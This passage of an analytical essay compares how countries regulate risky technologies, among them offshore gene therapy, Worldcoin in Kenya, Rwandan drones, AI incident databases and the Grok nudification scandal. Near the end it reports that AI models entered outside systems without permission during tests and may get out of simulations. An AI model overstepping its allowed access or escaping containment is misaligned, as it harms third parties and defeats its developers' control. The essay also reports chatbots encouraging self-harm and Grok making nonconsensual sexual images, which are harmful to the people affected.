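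Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 and requires a licence for each patient. The regulator had approved all 32 applications it had decided on, according to *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*. The doctors used a related technique that moves the parents' chromosomes after fertilisation. In *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, they report that eight of the 22 women who had the procedure became pregnant. Eight babies had been born and one pregnancy was continuing. The share of mutated DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%.

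The British doctors measured all eight babies and counted the women who didn't become pregnant, so they can tell the next patient her chances. These figures don't show that the British babies were safer than the boy born in Mexico. The offshore route produced only one case, but that birth came seven years before Britain reported its first, in 2023.

### Gene therapy in a private city

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán where companies can choose to follow another country's regulations or propose their own. Minicircle, a biotech company from Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site there in 2021. It injects people with small rings of DNA that make the body produce more of certain proteins, in the hope of slowing ageing.

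Minicircle moved little besides the injection itself. Participants in one of its trials can take cognitive tests and give blood samples in the United States, but receive the therapy at a site "not under FDA jurisdiction", according to CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*. Unlimited Bio went further and incorporated in Próspera. Its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that the zone's lax regulations help the company pursue its aim of treating ageing with a set of gene therapies.

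These trials are unlikely to settle whether the treatments work. According to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah, an earlier Minicircle trial aimed for 43 participants. They gave blood before the injection and three months after it, and could report side effects through an online form. Even if none of the 43 suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be about 7%. If nobody gets a dummy injection, researchers can't tell a real improvement in memory from the effect of taking the same test twice.

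Minicircle is moving from trials to sales. *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* (Flook, 2026) reports that the company has opened a waiting list for a gene therapy that nobody has yet tested in rigorous trials, to be offered in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama. The customers are mainly foreigners who can afford the trip, so they, not poor islanders, take the risk, though hospitals in their own countries may have to treat any complications.

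Embryo editing would be harder to defend on those grounds, because the person with the edited genes has no choice and may pass the changes on. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had looked for places that allow the procedure, including the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, was reportedly considering Honduras. Parents could spend a few weeks abroad and return to a country that bans the procedure, where officials could only monitor the child's health.

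### Pesticides that European farmers may not use

European chemical companies can legally make and export pesticides that EU farmers aren't allowed to spray. The exporter has to notify the importing country, and for some substances it needs that government's explicit consent. The campaign groups Public Eye and Unearthed calculated from these notifications that companies planned to export about 81,600 tonnes in 2018 and nearly 122,000 tonnes in 2024.

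The 2018 figure includes Britain, which accounted for about 40% of the total and has since left the EU, so exports from the remaining countries more than doubled. Part of that increase came from new bans, since a pesticide enters the count once the EU bans it, even if exports of it stay the same. The notifications also record planned rather than actual shipments.

Much of the British total was paraquat, a weedkiller that Syngenta made in Huddersfield and that EU farmers have not been allowed to use since 2007. A mouthful can kill, and there is no antidote. The trade benefited the makers and the farmers who wanted a cheap weedkiller, but it endangered farm workers and people who swallowed the poison in a crisis because it was in the house.

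Sri Lanka's experience suggests how large the harm can be. It phased out paraquat and two insecticides between 2008 and 2011. Duleeka Knipe and colleagues found that suicides by pesticide fell by about half between 2011 and 2015, and that all suicides fell by 21%, so most people hadn't switched to another method. Other factors, such as better hospital care, may also have contributed. An earlier study of Sri Lankan pesticide bans found no drop in farm output, which suggests that farmers gave up little.

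Exporting a pesticide differs from moving a test because nobody learns much from the export. European regulators had already assessed the danger, and the importing country got an old product with a known fault. An AI developer could similarly keep selling a diagnostic program in countries without device regulators after replacing it with a safer version in Europe.

### Iris scans in Kenya

World, formerly called Worldcoin, offers people digital proof that they are human. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software turns the image into a code that identifies that person. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, which has American and German arms. Two related entities are registered in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. In Kenya, people who let the Orb scan them received cryptocurrency worth about $50. Americans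 couldn't get the cryptocurrency until 2025.

Kenya wasn't lenient on paper, since its 2019 data protection law requires companies to register, assess the risks of sensitive projects and obtain freely given consent. The data regulator discovered the iris scanning in March 2022 and told Tools for Humanity to restrict it that June. In September the company's lawyers replied that it would continue. Mass registration began in the summer of 2023, and crowds queued at shopping malls and a conference centre in Nairobi until the government suspended the project in August.

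Civil society groups sued. The High Court of Kenya, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), found that the companies had processed sensitive data unlawfully, without an adequate impact assessment, and had sent it abroad without authorisation. The judge also held that the consent was invalid because the tokens had induced poor people to agree, the explanations were vague, and the Orb's operators had often accepted the terms on users' behalf. She gave the companies seven days to erase the data under the regulator's supervision.

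Confirming the deletion took about six months. Nation's *Worldcoin* reports that Kenyan officials had travelled to Germany by November 2025 to watch it. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, writes that the data were on Amazon's servers in South Africa. If both are right, the officials may not have seen every copy deleted.

Techpoint Africa's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to delete biometric data in landmark privacy ruling* reports that over 300,000 people were scanned. At $50 per person, their tokens were worth about $15 million. The court ordered no compensation, and each side paid its own legal costs. According to The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data*, Kenya's chief prosecutor had already closed the criminal inquiry without any police action.

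The companies lost the data and the Kenyan market, at least for now. But the court's order came almost three years after the regulator's first instruction. In terms of the game between firms and governments described earlier, Tools for Humanity could evade the law because enforcement was slow. A company looking for a country with slow enforcement can't identify one by reading statutes.

### Blood by drone in Rwanda

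Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in October 2016. American rules at the time generally required the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight, which ruled out a delivery 50 miles away. Rwanda's government approved the longer flights and was also the customer. It needed them urgently because hospitals on bad mountain roads could wait hours for blood, and blood products don't keep for long.

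In a 2022 study, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 orders delivered to 20 health facilities between 2017 and 2019. Drone deliveries took 50 minutes on average, which was 79 to 98 minutes faster than road deliveries, depending on how they estimated the driving time. About seven fewer units of blood expired each month, a fall of 67% after a year, because doctors who can get blood within the hour don't need to stockpile it.

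The study didn't measure deaths. Zipline cites University of Pennsylvania research in which its service was associated with 51% fewer hospital deaths from bleeding after childbirth. Researchers elsewhere need to confirm such a large effect, since Rwanda was also improving its maternity care in other ways. Still, severe bleeding can kill within hours, so faster blood deliveries very probably saved some lives.

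In Rwanda, the people under the drones' flight path lived in the country that received the blood. The drones were light and came down by parachute if they failed, and a crash would have been obvious at once. The government could also stop paying. Zipline used its experience in Rwanda to run emergency flights in North Carolina in 2020 and obtain a US air carrier certificate in 2022. Kenya also received a Californian technology early, but unlike Rwanda, it had not asked for one.

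### Is there a race to the bottom?

Many people fear that such moves will start a race to the bottom, in which companies leave for lenient countries and governments weaken their rules to keep them. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns of this for AI but gives no data on how often companies move. Economists have studied the question for decades in polluting industries. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American imports, Rema Hanna studied American multinationals, and Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr studied the Kyoto Protocol, which limited some countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

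| Study | Change in the rules | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Levinson and Taylor, 2008 | Pollution control costs in a US industry rose by 1% | Net imports rose by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada |
| Hanna, 2010 | The US tightened its Clean Air Act | Affected firms' foreign assets rose by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9% |
| Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015 | Some countries accepted Kyoto limits | The carbon embodied in their imports from countries without limits rose by about 8% |

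Strict pollution rules push some production abroad, but not mainly to the most lenient countries. Hanna found that the affected firms didn't favour poor countries, and Levinson and Taylor found a bigger effect for Canada than for Mexico. Pollution control is a small part of most factories' costs, and firms also need ports, skilled workers and reliable electricity. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker calculated that American factories' emissions of most air pollutants fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, mostly because firms made the same goods more cleanly.

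A small average effect can hide serious harm in one place. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, more American car batteries went to Mexico for recycling. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that more babies were then born underweight near the Mexican recycling plants.

The second half of the theory, that governments respond by lowering their standards, has weaker support. David Konisky found that American states adjust their environmental enforcement in response to their competitors', but they tighten it as well as loosen it. Experimental medicine may be different. In 2025, after longevity enthusiasts lobbied for it, Montana passed a law allowing clinics to sell drugs that have completed only the first phase of human trials. The New Republic's *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death* notes that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy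 Jr., wants to cut FDA regulations and speed up approval of gene and cell therapies. Próspera may have played little part in either decision, but it gives campaigners for looser rules a working example.

### Strict data laws and new data centres

Most AI companies could move more easily than a steelworks. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) studied an industry closer to theirs, tracking data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that period, 71 countries had laws on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as the GDPR. The researchers compared countries that had just passed such a law with countries that never did or hadn't yet.

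Data centre openings rose by an average of 0.68 a year, or 21%, whereas they should have fallen if strict laws drove investment away. That estimate is very uncertain, and the data are also consistent with a modest fall. The clearest increase was in countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers and so handle a lot of personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 data centres a year, or 33%, which is barely statistically significant. Poorer countries saw almost no increase.

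Governments that pass data laws might also be subsidising data centres. To check this, Kässi and Lehdonvirta looked at cryptocurrency mining sites, which benefit from similar subsidies but don't handle personal data, and found no increase. They also found no sign that neighbouring countries lost data centres. They could not have detected a move from Europe to America, although they think one unlikely because distance slows the service. Their data cover large, listed owners best, so the pattern may differ for smaller data centres.

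The result probably differs from the one for pollution because a factory can move away and still sell to its old customers, whereas a company that wants German customers' data must obey the law on that data wherever it puts its computers, and a data centre in Germany makes compliance easier. This is encouraging for AI regulation that applies based on where users are. But building a data centre is different from launching a risky product, and companies may have built locally while offering fewer services, which the study didn't measure.

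### What a host country can gain and lose

The gains are clearest when the host country needed the product anyway. Rwanda got faster blood deliveries years before most rich countries had anything similar, and its aviation officials learned to supervise long drone flights. Investment is a less certain benefit. In July 2026 Próspera announced that Merck Life Science intended to help develop biotechnology in the zone, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026). That plan may not go ahead, and a clinic that treats visiting foreigners employs few people.

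Host countries can also find it expensive to withdraw lenient rules. Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in 2022, and the developer filed an international arbitration claim in response for almost $11 billion, about a third of the country's annual output. The Honduran Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional, but the companies were still there two years later. A government that promises an investor lenient rules for decades may therefore have to pay heavily to tighten them after an accident.

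Public backlash can affect people who had nothing to do with the original project. In Mexico, conservative politicians were already promoting restrictive amendments on fertility treatment. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano write that these politicians used Zhang's case to argue for passing the amendments quickly, despite their flaws. The proposals would have banned all experiments on embryos and restricted surrogacy for single people and same-sex couples.

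The company may also be unable to compensate the people it injures. In the earlier example, the skin chatbot's developer expected a 10% chance of serious harm that would cost it $60 million. A $1 million study that halved this risk would cut its expected loss by $3 million, so it would do the study. But if it launches abroad through a subsidiary that owns only $2 million, it can lose no more than that. The same study then cuts its expected loss by only $100,000, and a developer that cares only about money will skip it. The host country can restore the incentive by requiring insurance or a deposit large enough to cover the harm, although this would also keep out some small companies with good products.

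### Laws that follow the product

A government can apply its law to anyone who serves people in its territory, as the EU does with the GDPR. The AI Act also covers a provider abroad if people in the EU use its system's output. This removes most of the benefit of moving a company, since a chatbot developer in Próspera would owe its German users the same duties as one in Berlin.

To enforce a law against a foreign company, a country needs someone within its reach to act against. The foreign companies behind World argued in a Kenyan court that they had not been properly served with court papers. The judge rejected this because they had agents and lawyers in Kenya who had already taken part in the case. For much the same reason, the AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU. A small country has less power to demand this, because a company can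 leave it without losing much.

A law that protects patients at home doesn't cover those who fly to Roatán for treatment. Their government can regulate only what happens before and after the trip, for example by stopping a company from advertising or preparing the treatment in their home country. The FDA had a case against Zhang because his team made the embryo in New York. If the team had done everything in Guadalajara, American officials would have had much weaker grounds to act.

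Governments can also ban exports. Since 2022, France has prohibited the export of pesticides containing substances banned in the EU, but the law didn't cover the pure active substances, so companies could ship those and have them mixed abroad. An export ban also overrides the importing country's judgment. A country with malaria may reasonably accept an insecticide that Sweden doesn't need, and an American ban on exporting unapproved drone services would have left Rwandan hospitals waiting for deliveries by road. Export bans are easier to justify when the danger is well established and the importing government can't control how people use the product.

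### Shared standards and supervised trials

Countries with few experts can rely on checks that others have done. The World Health Organization already assesses vaccines and some medicines, and many governments use its decisions. United Nations University proposes a similar system for AI, in which governments would recognise each other's core safety standards and developers would keep an auditable record of how they trained and tested each model. Companies would then have less reason to look for the weakest regulator, and good products would reach small countries sooner.

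But companies can also shop within a shared system. Under Europe's old rules, device makers could choose which notified body would assess their product. In 2012 undercover journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same kind of faults as a recalled one, and found a Slovak body willing to approve it. A shared standard therefore needs someone to oversee the bodies that apply it. It also can't replace local testing where people or conditions differ. The skin chatbot, for example, would need local testing where patients' skin colour differs.

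The third remedy is to let foreign firms run trials under the host's supervision. Under international guidelines on medical research, a study in a poor country should address local health needs, and people there should have access to the product if it works. Rwanda's drones would easily meet this standard, but injections against ageing for visitors to Honduras would not. A host could also require insurance, independent follow-up of all participants, and publication of results, including failures. It would need enough trained staff to be able to stop a trial. Small countries could pay for these staff through fees or share them with their neighbours.

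Strict countries can reduce the demand for offshore trials by offering a supervised domestic route. Congress barred the FDA from considering Zhang's application at all, however strong his evidence, while Britain approved similar treatments one patient at a time. A domestic route wouldn't attract every company, because some go abroad to avoid the cost of a proper trial. But it would make those companies easier to distinguish from ones that had no lawful way to run a trial at home.

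## Does a country's regulatory tradition predict how safe its AI is?

Nobody can yet say whether AI is more dangerous in permissive countries than in precautionary ones, because no country measures AI harm in a way that allows a fair comparison with others. Several public databases list AI incidents, but the number of entries for each country depends on how many people use AI there, what journalists are free to report and which language they write in, as well as on how often AI hurts someone.

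### How an incident gets into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters between a harm and a database entry. If the skin chatbot misses a melanoma, someone has to discover the cancer and realise that the chatbot's advice delayed treatment. A record of the advice has to survive, someone has to make it public, and the database has to pick up the report. The case must also fit the database's definition of an incident. A dramatic crash is much more likely to pass these filters than a slow harm that affects many people slightly.

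The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles for editors to check. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, so the reading habits of a small group affect what it contains. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that AIID entries rise when the public pays more attention to AI, and that journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine.

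The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to sort them. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor groups articles over four days, so a story that returns to the news months later can be counted as a second incident. A third database, AIAAIC, also covers controversies such as job losses and misleading marketing. It listed 1,009 incidents and 411 wider issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

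All three draw mainly on English-language sources, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a tiny fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AIID. A credit-scoring program that unfairly penalised certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English might never appear in any of them.

A database built from news reports also can't include incidents that journalists aren't allowed to publish. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. There is no official count of the cars involved in the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage, even though it happened in public.

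Reporting duties make a country's AI look less safe. American law requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which gives journalists a regular source of cases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla among the most frequent deployers in the AI Incident Database (AIID), with 39 incidents, or 6% of the total. Tesla also has many cars on the road and a famous chief executive, so the figure is weak evidence of how safe its cars are compared with other companies' cars.

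Broader reporting duties won't fix this soon. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the largest general models, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no mandate to publish them. California's and New York's laws cover only a handful of developers and very severe events. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

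### The safer country with more incidents

Suppose people in two countries use the skin chatbot for a year. Country A has a free press and a reporting law, and country B has neither.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the chatbot | 20 million | 10 million |
| Serious harms | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share of harms that reach the database | 10% | 1% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 2 | 1 |
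| Actual harms per million uses | 20 | 100 |

Country A has fewer than half as many harms as country B but four times as many recorded incidents. Dividing recorded incidents by the number of uses still makes A look twice as dangerous, when its actual rate of harm per use is a fifth of B's. A researcher would also need to know what share of harms each country records, and nobody has that data.

Comparing a country with itself over time is easier. If country A's recorded incidents rose from 40 to 60 while use doubled, and the share of incidents that reached the database stayed at 10%, then harm per use fell by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because a stable reporting bias cancels out.

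Mengesha and colleagues examined American conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an apparent sixfold increase. Using OpenAI's published figures, they then estimated that such failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and their own model gave only a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew.

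### Other reasons for a gap between countries

Even with perfect counts, a difference in safety between countries may not come from their rules. People in different countries may use the same product for different things, and a million questions about recipes are less risky than a million about chest pain.

A country's wealth can raise or lower its figures for harm from AI. The same driving error may kill fewer people in a rich country because ambulances arrive sooner. In a country with hardly any dermatologists, a chatbot that misses 15% of melanomas may still save lives, because many patients would otherwise see nobody. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents, which is even harder to count than the harm it causes.

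A country's incident count can also depend on which companies are based there. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. If a researcher assigned each incident to the developer's home country, a mistake made in Nairobi by an American company's chatbot would count against the United States, whatever Kenyan law required.

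Finally, a country that gets a product early is exposed to faults that later versions fix. Suppose the chatbot's first version causes 50 harms per million uses and the second causes 10. A permissive country has a million uses of each, so its average is 30. A precautionary country that waits for the second version has an average of 10. It looks three times as safe, though its officials may only have delayed the launch. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the higher recall rate of medical devices launched first in Europe.

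### Isolating the effect of a rule

A study could avoid these problems by comparing versions of a single product made under different rules. Chest X-ray software, for example, differs between Europe and America. Researchers could run both versions on the same scans, so that differences between German and American patients wouldn't affect the results, and count missed diseases and false alarms. This would measure how the rules affect the software's accuracy, but not how doctors respond to the software.

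Another method is to compare a country before and after a change in its law, with a similar country as a control. Suppose harm per million uses falls from 50 to 30 after country A passes a law, and from 40 to 32 in a neighbour that passed none. The neighbour's fall of 8 probably reflects better technology, so the law accounts for about 12 of country A's fall of 20. Economists used this design to study Italy's block on ChatGPT. It works only if harm would have followed similar trends in both countries without the law, which is doubtful if country A passed its law because of a scandal.

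New laws often also require incident reporting, which can hide their benefit. If a law cut country B's harms from 1,000 to 500 but raised the recorded share from 1% to 5%, recorded incidents would rise from 10 to 25. Studies should therefore measure harms with data that the law doesn't affect, such as hospital records or insurance claims.

A third design uses laws that set a threshold for revenue or computing power. Researchers could compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it, but very few companies train models of that size, and some might stay below the threshold on purpose. A state-directed government could run a better test by drawing lots among cities that want a pilot zone. Apart from the technology itself, the winning and losing cities would then differ only by chance.

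Researchers can also test online products themselves, for example by sending a chatbot the same requests from several countries and recording which ones it refuses in each. This method doesn't rely on journalists or official reports, and it would have worked well for studying the largest scandal about a consumer AI product in early 2026.

### Grok and its many regulators

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and is part of his social network X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) traces the scandal to picture-editing tools that arrived in late December 2025. Users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to remove the person's clothes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

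Such figures depend on both legal definitions and counting methods. Australia's online safety regulator said the child-related examples it had reviewed didn't meet the Australian threshold for child sexual abuse material. An incident database might record thousands of images as a single entry.

The case allows an unusually direct comparison of regulators because the same product caused the same kind of harm in many countries within days. Most of the dates up to February come from a Reuters list in The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

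| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Orders X to take the content down and report back within 72 hours |
| By 12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opens an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California's governor and attorney general | Demand answers from xAI |
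| 26 January | European Commission | Opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Search X's office in a criminal investigation |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sue Musk's companies |
| 2 December | EU | Ban on AI tools that make such images begins to apply |

Governments that could act by order were the fastest to take hard measures. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Malaysia restored access later in January after X added safeguards. The Philippines agreed to restore access after the developer promised to remove the image-manipulation tools.

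British officials started almost as quickly but faced a much longer process. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but only after sending provisional findings and hearing the company's reply. It needs a court order to block a site. The case was still open in mid-October. That month Ofcom's head of online safety told a parliamentary committee that the court route was too slow for urgent cases and suggested a power to order interim measures (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*).

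The British law also had a gap. It covered images shared on X, but Ofcom couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal ones. Heywood and Znaty, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explain that some chatbots fell outside the Act altogether, and that the government said in February it would include them. Since 6 February it has also been a crime in Britain to create a fake intimate image of someone without their consent.

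The EU's Digital Services Act was the most precautionary law on paper. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks before anyone has proved harm. But X assesses its own risks, and Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The law did not keep the feature out of Europe, and by early December the Commission still hadn't decided its case.

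The American response fits the permissive tradition better. Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX ten months after the uproar (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They argue that the companies harmed consumers by leaving safeguards out of Grok's design (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). If the states win, the judgment may deter other developers, but it would come too late to protect the people in the pictures.

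### What changed for users

xAI made its main changes within about two weeks of the first official complaint. It first limited image tools to paying subscribers, after which the flow of images slowed but didn't stop, as The Record reported. On 14 January it restricted image editing for everyone. It also used people's locations to stop them generating images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming the jurisdictions.

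The limit to subscribers was already in place when Ofcom opened its case, and the restrictions of 14 January came two days later, before the Commission opened its own. Several governments were pressing xAI at once, so nobody can attribute the result to any one of them. The location block suggests that the content of national law mattered more than the speed of the regulator, because users in countries that had banned such images lost the feature even if local officials had done nothing, while users elsewhere could keep part of it.

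The restrictions also didn't fully work. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures on request even when users said the subjects hadn't agreed, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom's investigation did produce one clear change, which was that X fixed a separate fault that had let some users see pornography without verifying their age.

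Quickly blocking a chatbot cuts off every lawful use along with the unlawful one, and people can get around the block with tools that hide their location. A government can also use the same power that lets it block a chatbot overnight for generating fake nude images of real people to block one for criticising a minister.

### The EU's new ban

The European Commission didn't originally want a new law, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that existing legislation was adequate, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Lawmakers still added a ban to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed the previous November for other reasons. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, as ComplexDiscovery reported, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's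 *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The AI Act ban covers selling or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

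On the day the EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available there. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. This may yet get results, but an authority can act against an app store in Europe much more easily than against an anonymous site abroad.

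Banning an app also leaves its underlying model in place, so someone else can use the model to build the same thing. The research group AI Forensics audited small applications on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and found that only 3% moderated their own output, according to The Next Web.

### Harm that crosses borders

xAI's location block depended on where the user was, but the person in the photograph could be anywhere. A man in a country without a ban can undress a picture of a woman in Sweden and post it where her colleagues will see it. One of the early cases involved Sweden's deputy prime minister. Swedish law can remove the feature from Swedish users without protecting Swedish women from everyone else.

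This means that a country's safety record does not reflect its own rules. The harm occurs in Sweden, the user obeys another country's law, and the developer is in the United States. A table of harms by country would count the harm under Sweden, even though Sweden's rules had the least influence on the product. The problem is much smaller for robotaxis, which can hurt people only on streets where a government has let them drive.

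Enforcement has the same weakness. Griffiths told the committee that Ofcom finds it especially hard to collect fines from overseas sites with no assets in Britain. A site may also block British users while under investigation and let them back in later, and Ofcom can't currently ask a court for an order to prevent that.

### Harm before launch

In 2026, models from several American companies entered real outside systems during tests. The owners of those systems hadn't agreed to take part, and it made no difference to them whether the model was on sale in their country. Rules that apply only once a company launches a product may do nothing to prevent this.

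The EU's AI Act exempts closed tests but not planned tests in real-world conditions. A test that the developer meant to keep in a simulation fits neither category well if the model gets out of the simulation. If the model is already on sale in the EU, the duty to report serious incidents might apply, although the Act's definition of "serious" excludes many break-ins that do little damage.

California's frontier law goes furthest because it covers internal use. But it requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a model enters a company's servers and only copies files, its developer may not have to tell the state. Neither China's rules on generative AI nor any British statute on AI covers such tests.

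Older laws fill part of the gap. Most countries ban unauthorised access to computers, but these crimes usually require intent, which a developer who believed the test was closed can deny. The victim could sue for negligence. Under EU data protection law, an organisation has to notify the regulator if personal data it holds leaks, so the company whose systems the model entered may have to report the incident, while the developer has no equivalent duty.

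Other risky technologies face stricter rules at the testing stage. California requires permits for road tests of self-driving cars, and medical researchers need an ethics committee's approval to try a new implant on patients. None of the AI laws above requires permission to test a general model. The permissive, precautionary and state-directed traditions differ much less on testing than on public launches, so the danger from testing depends mainly on where the developers are and how careful they are.

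### Who should pay for the lessons?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly through trial and error, and that demanding proof of safety in advance prevents the trials that would reveal safer methods. OpenAI defends gradual public release on similar grounds. On this view, a permissive country may have more accidents at first but learns sooner how to prevent them. Critics reply that the developer earns revenue and learns from accidents that hurt other people.

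Public use finds rare faults faster than a closed trial. Suppose a fault in the skin chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. A closed trial with 1,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. A public launch to a million people would produce about 100 cases, enough to reveal the pattern.

But a first release to 30,000 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and would harm about three people on average. People could learn most of what they would from the 100 cases, with far fewer users harmed, as long as someone follows up all 30,000. Without follow-up, people might learn nothing even from the 100 cases, much as European doctors learned little from stents whose results nobody recorded systematically. However, small releases miss faults that appear only at scale, such as many robotaxis stopping at once.

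Chatbots' responses to people in distress are some of the best evidence that companies can make AI safer by learning from its use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT gave undesirable answers in about 60% of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025, and in about 8% by the end of that year. Real conversations and lawsuits probably contributed to the improvement. But it came more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, following millions of bad answers to people who hadn't agreed to be test subjects.

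The case for early release is much weaker for Grok. Websites that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so the misuse was easy to foresee, and a few employees with some test pictures could have found the weakness in an afternoon. xAI learned little from the public launch that it couldn't have learned privately. Many of the people it harmed didn't use Grok, so they had received nothing in return for the risk.

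The case for permissive launch rules is strongest when faults are rare and hard to predict, the first users are few and willing, and the developer can withdraw the product quickly. Liability can make the developer compensate injured people for some of the harm, but only if they can discover what happened and find someone to sue. For example, a woman may be unable to do either if an anonymous user alters her picture on a foreign website.
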